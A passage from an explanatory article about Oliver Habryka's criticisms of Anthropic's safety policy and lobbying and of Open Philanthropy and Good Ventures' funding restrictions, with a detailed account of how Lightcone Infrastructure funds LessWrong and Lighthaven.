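As the argument continued, Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on risks from models it uses internally. Habryka asked him to say "intending" instead. He said the company had just explained at length that its policy was open to revision, so nobody could later accuse it of breaking a commitment.

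### Regulation

Habryka wants Anthropic to say openly that the current path to human-level AI poses an unacceptable risk to humanity's survival. In his list for Hubinger, he asked the company to call on policymakers to "stop, delay or hinder" that development. He also wanted it to name the training methods it considers most dangerous and either avoid them or complain loudly about their use.

Other critics focus on what the company told legislators. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* alleges that Anthropic lobbied against making safety policies like its own mandatory, and that it mostly did not support SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Samin's summary simplifies Anthropic's position. The company asked for amendments, and after the legislature made many of them, its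 chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Amodei favors starting with laws that require companies to disclose what they are doing and adding binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that this is too slow for the dangers he describes. California took almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, while Amodei suggests that stricter rules might be necessary in less than a year. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz broadly agreed with Habryka's criticism of the same essay by Amodei, which he read as a commitment to keep racing.

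The revised safety policy has made this argument harder for Anthropic to make. One commenter on Karnofsky's post noted that SB 53 requires companies to have a safety framework and follow it. If a company can rewrite its framework so that it never requires stopping, the law has less force. Another commenter cited Karnofsky's remark that the matter cannot be left to the companies and asked what Anthropic was doing about it. A defender of Anthropic answered that the new reports and outside reviews are meant to encourage independent auditing and legislation. That may be true, but much of the benefit depends on legislators passing those laws. In October 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

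Habryka's wider complaint is about strategy. He says that around 2023, people concerned about AI had to choose what to ask governments for. He and others wanted to tell policymakers that AI progress was already too fast, and to limit the computing power companies could use to train models. He argues that most of the field's resources instead went to a plan in which organizations such as METR and Apollo would test models for dangerous abilities, and companies would commit to taking precautions if the tests found any.

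Other readers thought this exaggerated the share of effort involved. Someone on Habryka's side had the impression that it was around 60 percent of talent and funding, but hadn't counted. Someone from METR answered that only two or three of its current staff had previously worked full-time in technical safety research, while another commenter listed more than a dozen staff who had been around the field for years. One person who had disagreed with Habryka about safety policies now thought his view had held up better than their own.

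The failure of the second plan does not show that the first would have worked. A defender of the policy replied that there had been almost no political appetite for slowing AI immediately, and that the last few years had been even worse news for people who wanted a pause than for those who wanted conditional rules. The counterargument was that political support was close to what one could have expected in 2023. A short pause would have been valuable mainly because it would have made later ones easier.

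### Does a careful company make the race safer?

Anthropic's defenders believe that others will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. In their view, a careful company that stops would lose access to the most advanced models and much of its influence, while less careful companies carried on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Hubinger thinks Anthropic is "very good", though he tells readers to take into account that he works there. He also points out that its founders explicitly set out to make AI go well.

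They can also point to some results. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping people produce chemical and biological weapons. This required cooperation from teams with different priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and legislators in California and New York later put the idea into law. Karnofsky wants to get as much safety as possible for each unit of harm to the business, because he thinks small improvements are worth having. These improvements count for much less to someone who believes that only far stronger measures could prevent a disaster.

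Critics answer that the reasoning behind Anthropic drives the race. In evhub's thread, a reply explaining one of the items on Habryka's list argued that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all worried that somebody else would get there first and impose their values on the world. OpenAI's early correspondence partly supports this. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Each new company can reason this way, which gives the others another competitor to fear.

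Some critics doubt that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier. One commenter in the thread guessed that a model 25 percent worse would be nearly as profitable, and that the company could compete on ease of use. The commenter gave no supporting figures, and customers who can easily switch may leave for a better product. But Anthropic's defenders also need to show that its safety work outweighs its contribution to the AI race, and nobody can observe how its rivals would have behaved without Anthropic.

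Anthropic also draws people away from independent work. One contributor to the thread worried that the company now employs so many of the most capable safety researchers that its way of thinking shapes the whole field, even if each person joined for good reasons. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes Carlsmith's move from the field's largest funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Carlsmith spoke only for himself, but he showed the essay to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it.

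Habryka's older theory of incentives applies here, since people whose wealth depends on Anthropic have a reason to believe that working there is right. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that so few readers had mentioned Karnofsky's financial interest through his marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Such interests are a reason to check what employees say, but they do not make it false, and some employees, such as Thomas, still criticize the company publicly.

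In early 2026 Habryka thought Anthropic should stop building more capable models and campaign for a pause. He did not want the old policy to be its reason for stopping, because the company would then seem to have trapped itself with a careless promise and to want to hold everyone else back. In February Karnofsky wrote that the political will for a slowdown was missing. A commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, replied that Dario Amodei had helped to cause this by repeatedly dismissing the idea, and that if a frontier company said a pause was possible and desirable, it would change what governments were willing to do. Amodei called for a slower pace later that year.

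## What does Habryka say is wrong with Open Philanthropy, and how does Lightcone get its money?

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pays for most of them. Habryka argues that Moskovitz's concern for his reputation now determines much of what Open Philanthropy can support. Habryka has a direct interest, because Open Philanthropy was one of Lightcone's three largest funders until Good Ventures stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone.

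### The argument about reputation

Habryka set out the argument in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode released on April 28, 2025. He told Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Open Philanthropy's staff might still think a project was good and carried little risk of embarrassment, he said, but they had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. A project's reputational risk therefore had to be obviously low, so an odd-looking project could be rejected even if everyone who had studied it thought it harmless.

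The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Habryka was unhappy about that too. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

In an earlier LessWrong comment, Habryka said he believed Open Philanthropy favored grant applicants who seemed unlikely to say anything strange, annoy its allies or turn against it. He thought it would never state these conditions, because doing so would look bad, and that applicants who didn't infer them would get less money or none.

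Habryka's claim about criticism of AI companies was milder. He thought Open Philanthropy had stopped minding attacks on OpenAI because Altman's firing had already ruined relations between the two. He guessed that it was still "slightly risky" for a grantee to say Anthropic was harmful or should stop, but that mixing praise and criticism was fine. He said the worst damage was in other areas.

Habryka warned that he was speculating about behavior meant to be deniable and was more likely than usual to be wrong. He wrote that he could think of nobody who had shaped the field of AI safety and could still get Open Philanthropy funding for the work they considered most important. He then added the researcher Carl Shulman as a probable exception. He listed Joe Carlsmith, then an Open Philanthropy employee, among the people excluded.

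One reader thought Habryka overrated Open Philanthropy's importance, because its website listed only two people making grants for technical safety research. Habryka answered that it still gave roughly $50 million a year to such research, in a field he estimated at $400 million, and spent heavily on policy and on bringing in new people. Another commenter was less bothered than Habryka by organizations playing politics, but thought Open Philanthropy had blocked people who wanted to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. This commenter acknowledged that some of the gatekeeping might have prevented harm.

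### Good Ventures withdraws

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and would not normally add new ones in the near term. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. His staff would need a stronger case for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited time. Berger named only one affected area, research on whether AI systems could have moral standing. Forum readers also listed work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

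Nearly a year before the podcast, Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, said that Good Ventures had made the decision and had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits. Habryka replied that he was sure most of the staff expected a huge shift and thought they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger accepted an important part of this case by agreeing with "non-trivial", but he called "huge" a judgment call.

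The 5 percent figure is a poor measure of the effect on any one organization. According to Habryka, Good Ventures was also excluding whole organizations because of part of their work. He wrote in Lightcone's late-2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that a group involved in almost any "rationality community building" was ineligible, even if there was a strong case for its other projects. Habryka called this a blacklist. Moskovitz said in the forum discussion that broad exclusions had been necessary in practice.

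Moskovitz wrote many comments there, which now appear as anonymous because he deleted his account. He objected to the idea that he was simply protecting his image. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence mattered as well as money, and were "more finite than capital". His work in national politics, for example, had left him anxious about retribution, which he accepted because he believed in the work. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time but was not convinced that it deserved attention he could give to chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over.

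He also felt responsible for what he funded, and no longer wanted to find out that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He had first tried to deal with individual grants, but could not tell from his early impressions which ones he would later regret. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust the community by default, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either.

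Someone suggested giving an endowment to an independent group, which could then make the controversial grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him that critics would still blame him. He gave an example from San Francisco, where many people reviled him for supporting the district attorney Chesa Boudin. He had not voted for Boudin, and his only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work, made to a group that supported Boudin years later.

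Part of his complaint was specifically about rationalists. He thought their habit of judging ideas without regard to who holds them or how others will react made room for fringe opinions, even at other people's events. He wrote that he could not control the community's norms but could decide whether to pay for them.

Habryka thought Moskovitz was misjudging what would hurt the movement. He argued that the movement's strange ideas had helped attract other major donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Another commenter observed that most of the hostile press coverage was about areas Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz expected much more hostile coverage, but said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations.

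Habryka and Moskovitz nearly agreed about the motive. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about grants that might damage their reputation or were "weird" in some other way that would burden them. Moskovitz called this basically right, then withdrew his endorsement because readers took it to be about public relations alone. Habryka said he had meant the other burdens too. When the podcast came out, a reader complained in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that its summary had lost this distinction and made Moskovitz look worse. That criticism is fair, but the mechanism Habryka describes depends mainly on Moskovitz's lack of time to examine unusual grants, which Moskovitz himself confirmed.

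### Open Philanthropy's defense

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy works on AI governance and policy, answered several complaints soon after the November 2024 US election. He said most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had turned someone down were wrong, and that it often declined good projects because another funder suited them better. Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the past year had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

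Muehlhauser also wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and that senior people at the organizations he funded criticized them too rarely. A colleague had collected examples of staff and grantees criticizing the companies. This is good evidence against a general ban on such criticism, though Habryka had alleged only a small penalty for certain attacks on Anthropic.

Habryka had heard that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of center. Muehlhauser said it regularly recommended such work to several funders. When a reader asked whether Good Ventures was one of them, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy, but said the limits were much narrower than Habryka claimed. He added that, in his experience, there was more money available than good proposals.

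A critic in the thread replied that other donors could not fill the gap, because about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team. The critic put Good Ventures' giving at around $600 million a year, so the other 5 percent would be about $30 million. The critic counted one large project with outside funding as only about $10 million, after dividing the credit for it. The critic conceded that Good Ventures' share might be much lower in AI governance, the area Muehlhauser knew best.

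The restrictions later loosened. In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding research on the moral standing of AI systems, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, and some research on humanity's long-term future. His list did not include rationality community building. In Lightcone's next appeal, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, still seemed to have some kind of blacklist covering Lightcone.

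### How Lightcone pays its bills

Lightcone's three big funders had been Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving. By late 2024 only the Survival and Flourishing Fund was still funding Lightcone, and it could not replace the other two. Its grants depend on a panel of recommenders, and about half of them usually had to recuse themselves because they were friends with people at Lightcone. Tallinn and others had also provided $1.7 million toward the settlement with the FTX estate. Most of this was an advance on future grants, so Lightcone would receive only half of what the fund awarded it until the withheld half totaled $1.29 million.

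Habryka estimated that Lightcone had kept about one-sixth of its 2022 funding sources, that it had lost the two-thirds that came from FTX and Open Philanthropy, and that another sixth was going toward the advance. Lightcone had cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million. It got through 2023 with help from private donors, including $1 million each from Buterin and McCaleb and $100,000 from the blogger Scott Alexander.

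In late 2024, with about $200,000 in the bank, Lightcone asked the public for $3 million. It offered donors T-shirts, plaques and the chance to name parts of Lighthaven. A donor called Drethelin gave $150,000 and had a garden named after him. Habryka calculated that ads would bring LessWrong about $40,000 a year, while the site cost more than $1 million.

Lighthaven is the largest expense, but it also brings in money. Lightcone bought the property for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it, and pays $1 million a year in interest on the mortgage. The figures for 2025 look like this:

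| Lightcone's spending in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including that year's interest | $3.6 million |
| Lighthaven's revenue | $3.2 million |
| Gap that donations had to cover | $0.4 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| Total from donations | $3.1 million |

Donations over the year almost exactly matched the total. For 2026, Lightcone needed about $2 million and hoped to raise $3 million. Habryka wrote that if it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more, he expected to close the organization and sell Lighthaven. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5 percent to donations of up to $2.6 million. In June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a donation page with a $2 million goal, showed $1,457,155 raised. That was just above Habryka's $1.4 million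 threshold, though the page may not include gifts made by other routes.

### The remaining funder, and a rival to it

Habryka has criticized the Survival and Flourishing Fund even though he depends on it. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, he called the fund too cautious and its application process needlessly difficult. He was especially angry that it had stopped making fast grants to advocacy organizations. He said this had held up money that about 25 groups had been relying on, and guessed the total at between $3 million and $10 million.

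Habryka also updated his case against Coefficient Giving. He sees philanthropy as an extreme principal-agent problem, in which one person hires another to act for them but cannot easily check the work. A rich donor has to trust a stranger with a fortune and has no sales figures to show whether it is being spent well. Habryka thinks that GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded, dealt with this by publishing its reasoning for anyone to check, and that this helped persuade Moskovitz to trust Karnofsky's people with much larger sums. He says Coefficient Giving now rarely publishes such reasoning and makes many grants to protect its funders' reputations. Muehlhauser's and Berger's long public answers count somewhat against this, but they explain general policy and not the reasons for particular grants.

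His alternative builds on software Lightcone developed with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each recommender ranks organizations by which should get the first dollars, which the next, and so on. A donor chooses which recommenders to follow, and the software shows where the money would go before the donor decides how much to give, if anything. Joining therefore requires much less trust than setting up a foundation.

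Habryka told Chen he hoped to start with about $10 million in August. The description of an interview with Wolf Tivy, *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership*, puts the project he launched at $35 million a quarter. He is now competing with the funders he criticizes, so readers have another reason to check his account of them. He also mentioned people with valuable shares in AI companies as possible donors. If they donate, his project will distribute money earned at companies whose work he wants to stop.

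### Did the criticism cost Lightcone its funding?

No public document shows that Good Ventures dropped Lightcone because of Habryka's criticism. The best evidence is an account by Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone. He wrote that Good Ventures stopped funding the whole area before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and that he did not know what it would have decided. Good Ventures also withdrew from work on shrimp and wild animals, which had no connection with Habryka.

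A general policy therefore explains the final loss better than retaliation does, but may not explain everything. Habryka wrote during the 2024 discussion that Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for all of Lightcone's programs except LessWrong, and that this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a program meant to bring in new donors. He did not give the reason for the cut, though he conceded that it was reasonable to think Tallinn was better placed to pay for such work. Moskovitz also objected to the rationalists' habits of discussion, so a policy against funding their community would almost inevitably affect Lightcone, which runs their main forum.

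Losing the money may instead have made Habryka feel freer to speak, but he also spoke out while he had funding at stake. He attacked MacAskill and CEA in late 2022 and early 2023, when Open Philanthropy was still a funder, and in 2026 he criticized the Survival and Flourishing Fund while Lightcone depended on it. He did have less to lose in 2024, when he told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". A year later he still thought Open Philanthropy did net harm even apart from the restrictions, though he was much less confident about that. He guessed that it would probably have been good for the world if Karnofsky had stayed in charge.

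### Objections from donors

Some of the individuals Lightcone now relies on also have complaints. A former donor argued on the EA Forum that people who want to do the most good should give elsewhere. Lightcone's venue, Lighthaven, had hosted an event at which Altman spoke. When asked about this, Habryka said Lightcone would be fine with renting the venue to AI companies, even for recruiting people to make AI more capable, perhaps at a higher price as a kind of tax. The donor pointed out that Lightcone promises on Lighthaven's website to improve "humanity's long-term trajectory", and said friends regretted donating.

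Charging such companies extra would let Lightcone spend their money on work they might dislike. But Habryka had closed the Lightcone Offices partly because he feared the community was helping these companies. A surcharge makes sense only if the work it funds does more good than the recruiting does harm. Habryka's answer, as the donor reports it, contains no estimate of either. Donors have a stake in the decision because they covered about a ninth of Lighthaven's costs in 2025, in addition to the interest left over from 2024.

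The donor also accused Habryka of mishandling private information. The donor had told him about another organization's plans, hoping the two groups would coordinate, and messaged him right afterward asking him to use the information only for that purpose. Habryka replied a week later with "lol, no". He had already told some people, and he said he was free to because he hadn't agreed to any conditions beforehand, though he would not make the plans public.

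His position follows a common rule among journalists that a source must ask for confidentiality before speaking, and it fits the dislike of secrets he developed after FTX. Still, the request came immediately after the conversation, and the donor says the plans involved no wrongdoing that others needed to hear about. Commenters could not judge how much harm he had done because the donor kept the details vague. One would not recommend giving to Lightcone either, but was unimpressed that the donor measured Habryka against a character from a Yudkowsky web novel. The donor also asked Habryka to promise not to read established users' private messages on LessWrong without a good reason and his colleagues' knowledge.

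The donor's last complaint was that running and moderating a website shouldn't cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Habryka's account of 2025 gives some idea of where the money went. Rewriting much of LessWrong's code took about eight months of staff time, a choice he admits was controversial within his team, and moderators had to deal with a large number of AI-generated posts.

Open Philanthropy's research is a better test of whether the spending is worthwhile. In 2020 it asked about 200 people what had helped them do useful work on global risks. It estimated that LessWrong had cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours. Rose thought the method was broadly sensible but poor at detecting harm, since the people surveyed were those the field had helped. He also suspected that the returns on extra money for LessWrong diminish quickly, perhaps three to ten times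 more steeply than for many other grantees, though he called that number "very made-up". Still, he thought people who share Lightcone's goals and approach could reasonably consider it one of their best options for a donation.
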